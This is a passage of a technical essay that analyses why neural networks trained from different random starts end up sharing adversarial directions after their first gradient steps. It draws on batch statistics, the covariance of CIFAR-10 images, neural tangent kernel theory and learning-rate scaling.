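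The analysis assumes very small initial weights. If the first layer's weight vectors start with length of order α, we can compare the contributions to their movement by the time they have moved a distance of order α. The linear spike contributes movement of order α, the term with Ĉ contributes order α², and everything else contributes order α³. As α shrinks, each neuron's movement becomes nearly parallel to β̂. The result excludes neurons whose effective readout is close to zero.

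This is stronger than the rank-one theorem in one respect, because it bounds the error for each row and not just for the whole matrix. The bound holds because small weights keep w_j·x close to zero, where a smooth activation has almost the same slope for every image.

ReLU does not have this property, and the analysis excludes it by requiring an activation with three continuous derivatives. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Shrinking a weight vector w_j does not change the sign of w_j·x, so the slope at that input stays the same. The remainders in a ReLU network therefore do not vanish as the initial weights shrink.

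Dandi and colleagues also assume that training proceeds one layer at a time. This does not affect the first layer's first update, since the gradient at that step depends only on the initial weights. A more restrictive assumption is that each later layer starts with much smaller weights than the one before it. Common initialisation schemes do not do this.

The term with Ĉ differs between neurons because it contains w_j, but the matrix Ĉ is the same for all neurons that train on the same batch. Multiplying by Ĉ stretches each w_j towards the directions in which the squared projections of the images correlate most strongly with the label. In some of their experiments, Dandi and colleagues left out the linear term because such second-order directions seemed sufficient to extract the most relevant features. The update vectors of different neurons can therefore share more than one direction.

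The reasoning that gave 60° for one hidden layer can also be used to estimate the effect of depth in ReLU networks with ordinary initial weights. Consider a wide network with two hidden layers and perpendicular images. Two images put a given second-layer gate in the same state about 60% of the time. This is more than half because the first layer's activities are never negative, which makes them more alike than the images themselves. About 60% of the variance of b_j(x) is therefore common to all images, and the rest varies between images. With a batch of 30, the mean folded angle between update vectors is roughly 78°, compared with 60° for one hidden layer.

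More layers raise the mean angle further. *Meet You Halfway* (BenShmuel, 2022), a companion paper, used a fully connected ReLU network with four hidden layers of 500, 256, 128 and 32 neurons to classify handwritten digits. In a wide network of that depth, the common share of the variance would fall to about 28%, and the mean angle would be about 80°, only slightly below the 81.5° for random vectors in the space of 30 images.

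The measured angles of 73° to 75° lie between the 60° for one hidden layer and these higher values. Depth can explain why they exceed 60°, and the resemblance between photographs can explain why they stay below 78°. We cannot separate the two effects using the table, because every network in it was trained on photographs. Measuring the angles in a network with one hidden ReLU layer, first on random images and then on photographs, would test the 60° figure directly and show how much the structure of photographs changes it.

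## Why different batches push two networks the same way

In BenShmuel's measurements, neurons in two different networks received update vectors almost as similar as those of neurons in the same network, although the networks had trained on different images. Each network's updates share the label-weighted average of the inputs in its own batch, which we call β̂ for one network and β̂′ for the other. The two networks' updates can be similar only if β̂ and β̂′ lie along similar lines. This can happen because the two classes really differ, because photographs vary in only a few ways, or because all photographs share an average brightness. Batch size affects these three causes differently, and only the first makes β̂ and β̂′ more likely to point in the same direction than in opposite directions.

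### The difference between the class means

Let μ̂₊ and μ̂₋ be the average images of the two classes within a batch, and let s be the fraction of +1 labels minus the fraction of −1 labels. Rearranging the definition of β̂ gives

β̂ = (μ̂₊ − μ̂₋)/2 + s (μ̂₊ + μ̂₋)/2

If the batch contains equally many images of each class, s is zero and β̂ is half the difference between the two class averages. For cats and dogs, this is a faint, blurred picture of the average cat minus the average dog. Different batches give different estimates of the same picture, so the two networks receive the same signal with independent sampling errors, whose size depends on the batch size.

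The simplest model assumes that each image is x = yμ + z. Here μ is half the difference of the true class means and has length m, and z is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each of the d coordinates. Such noise is isotropic, meaning that it varies equally in every direction. Multiplying an image by its label gives μ plus noise of the same kind, so β̂ equals μ plus an error with variance 1/B in each coordinate. The squared length of the error is about d/B. In high dimensions, the errors of two batches are nearly perpendicular to each other and to μ. The dot product of β̂ and β̂′ is therefore about m², the squared length of each is about m² + d/B, and

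cos(β̂, β̂′) ≈ m² / (m² + d/B)

For small batches the cosine is about m²B/d, so doubling the batch doubles it. It reaches 1/2 at B = d/m² and approaches 1 for much larger batches. With m = 1, the best possible classifier in this model is right 84% of the time. For inputs with the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the formula gives:

| Batch size | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 89.4° |
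| 128 | 0.04 | 87.7° |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 75.5° |
| 3,072 | 0.50 | 60.0° |

At a batch size of 30, the expected cosine is smaller than the chance overlap of 0.018 between random vectors. ReLU gates halve it again for the update vectors of individual neurons, to about 0.005. BenShmuel's angles between networks correspond to cosines of 0.24 to 0.28 at this batch size. To produce cosines this large, the isotropic model would need m to be between 8 and 9, and a linear classifier would then make practically no errors. Using raw pixels to distinguish cats from dogs is much harder than that, so the isotropic model cannot explain the measurements.

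### Photographs vary in few directions

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so photographs vary far more in some directions of input space than in others. The covariance matrix Σ describes this variation. Its eigenvectors, the principal components, are perpendicular directions in input space, and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along them. The effective dimension summarises how widely the variance spreads:

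d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²) = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²

If r directions have equal variance and the rest have none, d_eff is r. If one direction has as much variance as thousands of other, equal directions combined, d_eff is only about 4.

Now suppose that the classes do not differ at all and that the inputs have mean zero. β̂ is then pure sampling error, with covariance Σ/B. The dot product of β̂ and β̂′ has mean zero and mean square tr(Σ²)/B², and the mean squared length of each vector is tr(Σ)/B. Dividing gives

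E[cos²(β̂, β̂′)] ≈ tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)² = 1/d_eff

*Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), a paper on quantum machine learning, sketches a proof of this general result. The approximation is good only when d_eff is large.

The batch size cancels, so a larger batch makes both vectors shorter but does not change the directions in which they are likely to point. The network's weights hardly matter either. A ReLU gate selects about half of the batch, and if x and −x are equally likely, the selected half varies in the same directions as the whole. Further layers change how much each photograph contributes, but the update vector is still a weighted sum of photographs. The predicted angle between neurons in different networks is therefore about the same for shallow and deep networks. The measured averages agree, differing by only about 2° between architectures.

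An angle of 74° has a cosine of 0.276, and 1/0.276² is about 13. Random vectors with only about 13 effective dimensions would therefore have a root-mean-square cosine of that size, even without a class signal. BenShmuel reports mean folded angles, so a closer comparison is the mean folded angle between random vectors in r equally varying dimensions, which is 74° when r is 9 or 10.

### The spectrum of CIFAR-10

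CIFAR-10 images have few effective dimensions. Prach and Lampert (2024) found in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that the first 16 of the 3,072 principal components of the training images carry 72% of the variance. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is smallest when these 16 components share their 72% equally, so d_eff can be at most 16/0.72², or about 31. The typical cosine should then be at least about 0.18, an angle of about 80° or less.

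A second measurement allows a closer estimate of the effective dimension. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) finds that the eigenvalues of the CIFAR-10 pixel covariance fall almost exactly as rank^−1.35 between ranks 11 and 200. Extending this power law to all 3,072 ranks gives an effective dimension of about 8.5. It also puts 73% of the variance in the first 16 components, close to the 72% that Prach and Lampert measured. However, the ten largest eigenvalues, which affect the effective dimension most, lie outside the fitted range, so their extrapolated values are still a guess.

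With d_eff at 8.5, the simple formula gives a typical cosine of 0.34. This is somewhat too high because a vector with an unusually large first component is also unusually long, which limits its cosine with other vectors. With this correction, the extended spectrum gives a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.29 and a mean folded angle of about 77°, only 1° to 3° larger than the measured angles. The covariance of photographs can therefore account for most of the measured similarity between the two networks' update vectors, even if cats and dogs have identical average images.

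The largest component is probably overall brightness. In *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022), the first principal component of a set of object images resized to 40 × 40 pixels separates dark images from bright ones and explains about 24% of the variance. This component alone limits the effective dimension of the set to 17. If the cats happen to be brighter than the dogs in one small batch and darker in another, β̂ points towards brighter images and β̂′ points the opposite way along nearly the same line.

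Larger images need not have a larger effective dimension. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) notes that d_eff stays of order one when the eigenvalues fall faster than 1/rank, as they typically do for natural images. BenShmuel's ImageNet experiment used batches of only 16 images, each with an input dimension of 196,608 (256 × 256 pixels in three colours). With m = 1, the isotropic formula would give a cosine below 0.0001, whereas an estimate based on effective dimension would give roughly the same alignment as for CIFAR-10. However, VGG11 is convolutional, so its first-layer updates combine small image patches instead of whole images, and the relevant effective dimension would be that of the patches.

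The directions with the most variance are not the most useful for classification. Prach and Lampert trained a convolutional network on only the first 16 components of CIFAR-10 images, and it reached 43% test accuracy on the ten classes. A network trained without the first 512 components, on the remaining 2% of the variance, reached 85%. The sampling errors in β̂ lie mostly in the high-variance directions, so two networks can move along similar lines in their first step without learning much that helps classification.

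Covariance alone does not explain the angle below 40° in the main run. An angle of 40° corresponds to a cosine of 0.77, which a random pair would rarely reach, since its cosine is typically 0.29. The main run used larger batches than the update-vector measurements, and Adam instead of SGD.

A class signal could make up the difference if it were large enough. For photographs, tr(Σ) replaces d in the batch-size formula:

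cos(β̂, β̂′) ≈ m² / (m² + tr(Σ)/B)

Suppose the average cat image and the average dog image differ by a tenth of a standard deviation at every pixel. The expected cosine is then 0.07 at a batch size of 30, 0.24 at 128 and 0.72 at 1,024. The class signal would exceed the random overlap at a batch size somewhat above 100. For a cosine of 0.77 at a batch size of 128, the two average images would have to differ by about a third of a standard deviation at a typical pixel. Anyone can measure this difference from the training images without training a network.

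### The mean image and the sign of the alignment

So far the inputs have had mean zero. Pixel values between 0 and 1 have a nonzero mean, so the mean image enters β̂ through the term s(μ̂₊ + μ̂₋)/2. Random batches rarely contain equal numbers of cats and dogs. In a batch of 128, a split of 70 to 58 is typical and gives s = 0.09. Although s is small, the mean image has a large norm, and for CIFAR-10 the mean-image term is typically about 1.9 times as long as the sampling error in the rest of β̂. Both shrink as 1/√B, so their ratio does not depend on the batch size.

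The network's initial output can add another multiple of the mean image. For small outputs, image i's weight in the gradient of the logistic loss is closer to y_i/2 − f(x_i)/4 than to y_i/2. If an untrained network gives nearly the same output f₀ for every image, the correction changes β̂ to

β̂ − (f₀/2) x̄

where x̄ is the mean image of the batch. Such offsets arise easily. *Linearly Constrained Weights* (2024) points out that the input to a neuron's activation function generally has a non-zero mean, which depends on the angle between the neuron's weight vector and the mean of its inputs. This mean differs between neurons, so their sum, and with it f₀, differs between independently initialised networks.

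The offset term does not shrink as the batch grows, unlike the label imbalance. It matches the typical imbalance term in size when |f₀| = 2/√B, which is 0.18 at a batch size B of 128 and 0.06 at 1,024.

Label imbalance and output offset both move a network along the mean image, but the sign can differ between networks. For example, one batch may have more cats and the other more dogs, or one network may start with a positive output and the other with a negative one. β̂ and β̂′ can then point in nearly opposite directions, although their folded angle is small.

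A rough calculation for uncentred CIFAR-10 pixels, with no class signal and no output offset, gives a mean folded angle of about 60° between β̂ and β̂′. Nearly one pair in five has a folded angle below 40°, and about half of those pairs point in opposite directions. The main run is a single pair, so the mean image alone could produce an angle that small without any real agreement between the networks.

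The update-vector measurements count against this explanation. Their averages of 74° to 76° are much closer to the 77° estimated for centred images than to the 60° for uncentred ones. This suggests that BenShmuel's program at least roughly centred the pixel values, although three runs are too few to be sure. If the main run used the same preprocessing, the mean image contributed little there too, and a stronger class signal or the Adam optimiser would have to explain the rest.

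Long before researchers studied early alignment, they noticed that uncentred inputs slow learning. *Centering Neural Network Gradient Factors* credits LeCun and colleagues with the advice to centre the activity of input and hidden units to speed up learning. This should help because one image changes a first-layer neuron's weight vector by a multiple of that image. If all pixel values are positive, all the weights increase together or decrease together, so training can raise some and lower others only by combining steps of opposite sign.

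The same paper proposes centring the error signals as well, which leaves the average error to the bias, a weight that does not multiply any pixel. If e_i is the error weight of image i and ē is its batch average, then

Σ_i (e_i − ē) x_i = Σ_i e_i (x_i − x̄)

Subtracting the average error therefore has the same effect on this sum as subtracting the mean image, and either one removes the contributions of label imbalance and output offset. In a ReLU layer, neither removes them completely, because each neuron responds to its own subset of images, which can have its own imbalance.

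### Gradient theory for unequal variances

The rank-one theorem of Ba and colleagues requires isotropic inputs. *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (Zhang, Moniri and colleagues, 2025) extends it to Gaussian inputs with a general covariance and shows that the first SGD step still adds approximately a rank-one matrix to the first layer, with β̂ as the shared direction. The inputs must still have mean zero, so the theorem does not cover the effects of the mean image.

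In their model, the label depends on the input through β*·x, where β* is a random direction. Their formula for the correlation between β̂ and β* also yields a batch-size formula. If the linear part of the target explains a share κ of the variance of the labels, then

cos(β̂, β̂′) ≈ κB / (κB + d_eff)

The effective dimension replaces d. With κ = 1/2 and a batch size of 30, the cosine is about 0.005 for isotropic inputs in 3,072 dimensions and 0.64 for inputs with an effective dimension of 8.5. A few dozen images per batch can therefore be enough for two batches to produce similar directions, with the same sign, in a space of thousands of dimensions.

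This agreement holds only if the label depends on the high-variance directions about as much as it would for a random β*. With so few effective dimensions, the result also varies considerably from one β* to another. If cats and dogs differ mainly in low-variance directions, or if a linear function explains little of the difference between them, the cosine is much smaller.

Agreement between the networks also does not imply that they have found β*. Zhang and colleagues show that for very large batches the cosine between β̂ and β* approaches

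(tr(Σ)/d) / √(tr(Σ²)/d) = √(d_eff/d)

The cosine similarity between the average update and β* is 1 for isotropic inputs and about 0.05 for inputs with 8.5 effective dimensions out of 3,072. The gradient multiplies β* by Σ, which gives more weight to the directions in which the inputs vary most. More data does not remove this bias, although some optimisers correct for it. Two networks can therefore receive almost identical updates that are nearly perpendicular to β*. These updates may still improve predictions, because most of the variation in β*·x comes from the high-variance directions.

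Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025), in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, study a single ReLU neuron trained by SGD on one new example at a time. They prove that the number of examples it needs to reach a fixed correlation with the target depends on the input covariance Σ, not directly on the dimension d. When the target has a linear part and the inputs vary substantially along the target direction, that number grows only slightly faster than tr(Σ)/λ₁. This ratio is 3,072 for isotropic inputs with 3,072 dimensions and about 3.3 for the extended CIFAR-10 spectrum.

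The same work shows how much the inputs matter even before training. Two random weight vectors w and w′ are nearly perpendicular, but w·x and w′·x typically have a correlation of order 1/√d_eff across the inputs. The responses of neurons in two untrained networks to photographs can therefore be noticeably correlated while the networks' adversarial directions are still nearly perpendicular.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

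The three sources of alignment make different predictions:

| Change to the experiment | Class-mean difference | Image covariance | Mean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign random labels | Alignment disappears | Alignment remains | Alignment remains |
| Subtract the mean image | Alignment remains | Alignment remains | Alignment disappears |
| Centre and whiten the inputs | Alignment follows the isotropic formula | Alignment disappears | Alignment disappears |
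| Average the signed cosine over many pairs | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |
| Increase the batch size | Alignment grows | No change | No change from label imbalance; output offset matters more |

Whitening rescales the principal components so that all have the same variance, which raises the effective dimension to d.

Much of this can be tested without a neural network. A short program could draw many pairs of separate batches from the cat and dog images, compute β̂ and β̂′ for each pair, and plot the signed cosine between them. Repeating this with random labels would show how much of the alignment comes from the class means. An experimenter comparing the signs of update vectors in networks with one hidden layer would first multiply each vector by the sign of a_j.

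Images of pure noise would provide another test. If each pixel is independent noise with mean zero, these calculations predict no alignment beyond chance. If the images instead have uncentred pixel values, uniform between 0 and 1, their mean is a grey image, and the mean folded angle between β̂ and β̂′ should again be about 60°, with either sign equally likely.

Two networks could also train on different tasks, with one telling cats from dogs and the other telling aeroplanes from cars. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* generalises its formula to vectors with different covariances Σ and Σ′, for which the mean squared cosine is about tr(ΣΣ′)/(tr Σ · tr Σ′). This is large when both sets of photographs vary mostly in the same directions, for instance in overall brightness. The two networks' updates should then lie along similar lines even though the tasks share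 no classes.

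## How a shared update becomes a shared adversarial direction

Two networks whose weights move in similar directions can still have different adversarial directions, because the adversarial direction depends on the whole weight vectors, which may still consist mostly of their random starting values after one step. The input-gradient formula shows why the neurons' movements add up rather than cancel, even though about half of the neurons in each network move along β̂ and half move against it.

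### Why opposite signs do not cancel

One SGD step changes w_j to w_j + (η a_j / 2)(c β̂ + r_j). If the output weights a_j stay fixed, inserting the new weight vectors into the formula gives

∇_x f(x) = Σ_j a_j s_j w_j + (ηc/2)(Σ_j a_j² s_j) β̂ + (η/2) Σ_j a_j² s_j r_j

where s_j is the slope of neuron j at x after the step. The first sum is the random component, the second term is a multiple of β̂, and the third collects the remainders. For training images perpendicular to x, the remainders of many neurons average out.

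The multiplier of β̂ contains a_j² because a_j sets how far and in which direction neuron j moves, and then also scales the neuron's contribution to the output. A neuron with a_j = 0.1 moves along β̂ and one with a_j = −0.1 moves against it, but the second neuron's contribution is also multiplied by a negative number. If both gates are open, both neurons therefore add the same positive multiple of β̂ to the gradient.

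A second network's multiplier is still positive if it has different output weights or a different number of neurons. This is expected because gradient descent raises the output on images labelled +1 and lowers it on the others, whatever the signs of the network's weights. If cats have the label +1, the step pushes each network's adversarial direction at a cat image against that network's own β̂, towards the average dog.

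*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows that two models have identical optimal attack directions in input space if the internal directions and output weights of one are a rotated copy of the other's. The rank-one updates of two networks with the same β̂ meet this condition when their vectors of output weights have the same length.

The squares remove only the signs inside each network, so β̂ and β̂′ can still point in opposite directions, for instance when the two batches have opposite label imbalances. The second network then gains a component that opposes the first network's. Because the multipliers are positive at every image, this should happen at nearly all test images or at almost none, so the sign would vary between pairs of networks but much less between images. Detecting this would require keeping the sign of each cosine, as *Shared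 Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) does in its measure of similarity between classifiers.

### When the output weights also move

The a_j² argument is exact only if the output weights stay fixed, as they do in the analysis of Ba and colleagues. BenShmuel does not mention freezing any layer. A network with a linear activation shows what changes when both layers move. Let W be the matrix of weight vectors, a the vector of output weights, and v = β̂/2. After one step from near-zero outputs,

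∇_x f = Wᵀa + η(‖a‖² v + WᵀW v) + η² (v·Wᵀa) v

The terms proportional to η always have a positive overlap with β̂. The last term has the sign of v·Wᵀa, which depends on whether the untrained network's gradient has a positive or negative overlap with β̂. That sign is random and differs between networks.

If a and the weight vectors have length about 1, the shared term is about as large as the random component when η‖v‖ is around 1. In a network no wider than the input dimension, the last term dominates only once η‖v‖ reaches around √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10. Between these values, the data determine the sign of the alignment. Far above √d, each adversarial direction still lies close to the line through its own β̂, but it may point either way along that line. Folded angles would show strong alignment in both cases.

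### The angle between two adversarial directions

Let κ now stand for the signed cosine between the two networks' shared updates, and no longer for a share of label variance. Let ρ be the cosine between the first network's adversarial direction and its own shared update, with both taken for the output f so that the label's sign drops out, and let ρ′ be the same for the second network. Each input gradient is then a shared part plus a random component. In high dimensions, the two random components are nearly perpendicular to each other and to both shared updates. Only the shared parts contribute to the dot product, and dividing by the lengths gives

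cos(angle) ≈ ρρ′κ

The neglected overlaps are typically no larger than the chance overlap between random vectors.

The previous section explained where κ comes from. ρ depends on how far the step moves the weights relative to their initial size, so it depends on the learning rate and the optimiser. If the shared component is r times as long as the random component in both networks, then ρρ′ = r²/(1 + r²). The second column of angles uses κ = 0.3, close to the typical size of the cosine that image covariance alone would produce.

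| Shared part ÷ random component | ρρ′ | Angle for κ = 0.9 | Angle for κ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 89.5° | 89.8° |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 85.7° | 88.6° |
| 1 | 0.50 | 63.3° | 81.4° |
| 3 | 0.90 | 35.9° | 74.3° |
| 10 | 0.99 | 27.0° | 72.7° |

A larger step can raise ρ towards 1, but the angle cannot fall below the angle between the shared updates. To reach 40°, as in BenShmuel's main run, |κ| must be at least 0.77. With κ = 0.9, the shared component must also be about 2.4 times as long as the random component.

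The formula predicts that the first network's direction at one image will align with the second network's direction at a different image almost as well as at the same image, because the multiple of β̂ changes little from image to image. The sign of the alignment should reverse when the two images have different labels. BenShmuel did not test this prediction. If the directions aligned only when both networks received the same image, β̂ could not be the main cause of the alignment.

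### How weak correlations between neurons add up

Two adversarial directions can be within 40° of each other even though BenShmuel measured angles of about 74° between the update vectors of single neurons. Each adversarial direction is a sum over many neurons, and two such sums can be much more alike than their individual terms.

Take N vectors from each network, all of length 1, and suppose that every pair has the same signed cosine q, both within and between the networks. The dot product of the two sums is N²q. The squared length of each sum is N + N(N−1)q, so the cosine between the sums is

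Nq / (1 + (N−1)q)

An angle of 74° means q = 0.276. The angle between the sums is then 38° with 10 vectors in each sum, 13° with 100 and 4° with 1,000. The angle shrinks because the vectors' shared part grows in proportion to N when they are added, while their unrelated parts grow only as √N.

In a sum over N neurons, the random component grows only as √N, because the initial products a_j w_j have unrelated directions, while the shared movement grows as N. With 100 neurons, the shared movement can therefore match the random component even if each weight vector moves by only a tenth of its length.

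The argument needs signed cosines, but BenShmuel reports folded angles, which discard the sign. Suppose instead that the update vectors are independent random draws that vary mostly in a few directions, with no preferred sign. A sum of 100 such vectors has the same distribution as one of them, apart from its length. Two sums would then typically be 74° apart, however many neurons contribute to them.

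In a network with one hidden layer, each product a_jΔw_j contains a positive multiple of β̂, so these terms add up within the network. Whether they agree with the terms in the other network depends on the sign and size of κ. Averaging over neurons removes the remainders r_j, but not the sampling error in β̂, which all neurons of a network share.

### The measured link between weights and adversarial directions

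BenShmuel explains early alignment in two steps. First, the update vectors of both networks correlate with one another. Second, when a network's weight vectors correlate with one another, its adversarial direction correlates with each of them. BenShmuel concludes that if the updates are large enough to dominate the weights, the two networks' adversarial directions will also correlate.

A second set of measurements supports the second step of the argument. BenShmuel took one SGD step with a learning rate so large that the initial weights became negligible. The table gives the average angle between each network's first-layer weight vectors and its own adversarial directions at 100 images.

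| Architectures | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow and shallow | 68.31° | 67.51° |
| Deep and deep | 72.78° | 72.61° |
| Deep and shallow | 66.01° | 66.9° |

These averages almost certainly use angles folded into the range 0° to 90°. Images of the two classes have roughly opposite adversarial directions after such a step, so unfolded angles would average close to 90°.

Both columns compare vectors within a single network, and correlation is not transitive. If one vector is 68° from a second, and the second is 74° from a third, the first and third can be perpendicular or as much as 142° apart. A chain of angles guarantees a positive correlation only if the angles sum to less than 90°. The chain here goes from one network's adversarial direction to a neuron in that network, then to a neuron in the other network, and then to the other network's adversarial direction. Its angles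 sum to about 210°.

Multiplying the cosines along the chain also fails to link the shared update to a shared adversarial direction. For the shallow pair, the product is 0.37 × 0.28 × 0.38, or about 0.04, an angle of 88°. This calculation follows one neuron in each network and ignores the others, whose common part could bring the two summed updates closer together. To establish the link, an experimenter would have to measure the angle between each adversarial direction and its network's summed update, and then the signed cosine between the two summed updates.

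The summation argument can also be used to roughly check whether the neurons of one network act together. If N vectors have a common signed cosine q and N is large, each has a cosine of about √q with their sum. Angles of 73° to 75° between neurons would then imply angles of 57° to 60° between neurons and the adversarial direction. With random signs, the angles between neurons and the adversarial direction would be about the same as those between neurons. The measured angles of 66° to 73° lie between the two predictions, and those for the pair of deep networks are close to the random-sign value.

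This comparison has two weaknesses. First, if BenShmuel computed the adversarial directions with the fast gradient sign method, the prediction for neurons acting together rises to between 64° and 66°, close to most of the measurements. Second, a step large enough to make all the initial weights negligible also overwrites the output weights, so the a_j² argument may no longer apply. The results also vary between runs. One network in the mixed pair is deep, yet neither angle in that row exceeds 67°, while the deep pair reaches almost 73°.

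### Deep networks and the neural tangent kernel

In a deeper network, the backpropagated signal b_j replaces a_j, so a_j² becomes b_j(x) b_j(x_i). This product is positive on average but can be negative for individual neurons. Its average, relative to the mean square of b_j, falls as layers are added, so depth weakens the shared term without reversing it.

A more general formula covers all layers at once. Let ∇_w f(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to all of the network's weights. One SGD step from near-zero outputs changes the weights by (η/2B) Σ_i y_i ∇_w f(x_i). To first order, the output at x therefore changes by

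(η/2B) Σ_i y_i K(x, x_i)

K(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x)·∇_w f(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how strongly a training step on one image affects the output at another. Differentiating with respect to x gives

∇_x f(x) ≈ ∇_x f₀(x) + (η/2B) Σ_i y_i ∇_x K(x, x_i)

where f₀ is the untrained network. The first term is the random component and the second is the shared update at x. In a very wide network, K depends on the architecture but hardly at all on the random weights. The second terms of two such networks with the same architecture then differ only because their batches differ.

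For a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights of ±1/√m, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, give the kernel as

K(x, x′) = (1/2 − θ/360°) x·x′

where θ is the angle between the two images. The factor in brackets is the fraction of neurons whose gates are open for both. It is 1/2 for images that point in the same direction, 1/4 for perpendicular images and 0 for opposite ones.

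Differentiating this kernel shows how the shared update depends on the test image x. Each training image contributes a multiple of itself plus a multiple of x. The training image's coefficient is 0.25 if the two images are perpendicular, 0.36 if their cosine is 0.34, and 0.14 if their cosine is −0.34. A cosine of magnitude 0.34 is typical for photographs with the mean image removed. The coefficient becomes negative only when the angle between the images exceeds about 130°. The shared update at x is therefore roughly β̂, tilted towards the training images that resemble x. This tilt comes from the remainders, which do not average out for such images, and from gates that the step opens or closes.

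For fully connected networks of any depth, the infinite-width kernel depends only on the lengths of the two images and the angle between them. The shared update is therefore always a combination of the training images and x, with coefficients that depend on the architecture. Tsilivis and Kempe note that a deeper network's kernel is a relatively simple function of a shallower network's kernel, and suggest that this could explain transfer between networks of different depths.

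### Testing the kernel prediction

Tsilivis and Kempe used the kernel to compute adversarial examples without access to a network's weights. Their formula covers all of training with a squared loss and a very small learning rate. At the start of training, it reduces to the sum of y_i K(x, x_i), which is the one-step result.

The experiments used two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden neurons. One task was to tell cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, using 5,000 images of each, and the other was to classify handwritten digits. Three networks with different random starting weights were trained on each dataset. Throughout training, the networks' loss gradients had a very high cosine similarity with those of the kernel. Attacks computed from the kernel lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the networks themselves, and eventually brought it to 0%. The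 gradients of networks with different starting weights also nearly coincided.

This is good evidence that training adds the same function to different wide networks. It is weaker evidence about early alignment, because the experiment removed both obstacles to that alignment. All networks for a task trained on the same images in full batches, which makes κ close to 1. Tsilivis and Kempe also subtracted the untrained output f₀ before measuring a network, because the kernel formula does not include it. This removes the random component and makes ρ close to 1. The formula ρρ′κ then predicts almost perfect agreement, as they found.

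Without the subtraction, the random component can remain even after a lot of training. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studies two-layer ReLU networks wide enough to fit their training data while their weights stay close to their initial values. It proves that the trained network's input gradient still has, with high probability, a positive overlap with Wᵀa, the direction determined by its initial weights. This overlap does not shrink to zero as the network grows. Two such networks can therefore fit the same data perfectly and still have different random components in their adversarial directions.

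An ordinary network's kernel also changes during training, which limits how far the initial kernel can predict. *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (Loo, Hasani and colleagues, 2022) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At various epochs, the researchers replaced the network with its linear approximation in the weights, which keeps the kernel fixed, and continued training. They tested whether adversarial examples from the linearised network fooled the fully trained one. Examples based on the initial kernel did not transfer at all. Transfer rose sharply as they moved the linearisation later within the first 15 epochs, and declined slowly when they linearised after that. The initial kernel can therefore describe the first small steps of training but still predict a trained network's weaknesses poorly.

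A shared direction can also persist when the weights move far from their starting values. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses two-layer ReLU networks with fixed positive and negative output weights. The data form k clusters with perpendicular centres of length √d, and each class contains several clusters. From small initial weights, gradient descent makes each neuron's weight vector a nearly even average of cluster centres, so the network does not learn to recognise each cluster separately. An input change of length order √(d/k) against these averaged features is then enough to fool the network, although other networks of the same form can withstand changes of order √d.

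Li and colleagues' result implies that independently initialised networks share a weakness, although they did not compare such networks. The data determine the cluster centres, so networks with different random weights should learn nearly the same averages of those centres and have the same vulnerable direction. With balanced classes, this direction is close to the difference of the class means, which β̂ estimates from the first batch. The vulnerability also depends on the labels. When Li and colleagues replaced the two class labels with a separate label for each cluster, they proved that the network learns the individual centres and becomes robust to changes of order √d.

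## How large the step must be

The shared update affects a network's adversarial direction only if its contribution is comparable in size to that of the random starting weights. The updates add up across neurons while the random weights partly cancel, so each neuron's weight vector needs to move by much less than its own length. How far it must move depends on the network's width.

### Two ranges of learning rate

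Ba and colleagues analyse the first step in a network with weight vectors of length about 1 and output weights a_j of variance 1/m. With the squared loss, the step moves neuron j's weight vector by approximately ηc a_j β̂, where c is the mean slope of the activation. They divide the network's output by a further √m and multiply the learning rate by √m, which leaves this movement unchanged.

A typical a_j is about 1/√m, so a single weight vector moves less and less as the network gets wider. The operator norm of the whole update does not shrink, because the squares of the m output weights sum to about 1. This gives two natural ranges of learning rate:

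| Learning rate | One weight vector | The whole weight matrix |
|---|---|---|
| η stays constant as m grows | Moves by about 1/√m of its length | The update's operator norm is comparable to that of the initial weights |
| η grows as √m | Moves by about its own length | The update's Frobenius norm is comparable to that of the initial weights |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so unlike the operator norm, it reflects how far individual neurons move. If η shrinks as the network grows, the step has no effect in the limit. If η grows faster than √m, the update becomes much larger than the initial weights and the inputs to the neurons grow without bound.

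The two ranges also differ in what the network can learn. After a step at a constant rate, retraining the output weights gives better predictions than before the step, but never better than the best linear function of the input. At rates that grow as √m, the network can outperform that linear function for some targets. Between these two ranges, Moniri and colleagues found that the hidden layer's outputs gain new components one at a time as the rate increases, each corresponding to a polynomial of higher degree. The weights still gain only the direction β̂. Since the gradient of any power of β̂·x is a multiple of β̂, the new components do not add new adversarial directions.

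### The threshold for a separate singular value

The singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, called singular vectors. In a random initial matrix, the singular values fill a continuous band whose upper edge is 1 + √(m/d), so no direction stands out. Ba and colleagues calculate when the first step pushes one singular value out of this band, and how closely its singular vector then matches the target.

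Suppose the linear part of the target function is b β*·x, where β* has length 1, and let τ be the root-mean-square value of the target. Define

θ₁ = ηc √(b² + τ²d/B)

θ₂ = ηcb

The square root is the length of β̂, so θ₁ is the size of the whole shared update and θ₂ is the size of the part along β*. The rest is sampling error from the batch. A separate singular value appears if

θ₁ > (m/d)^(1/4)

and the squared cosine between its singular vector and β* is then

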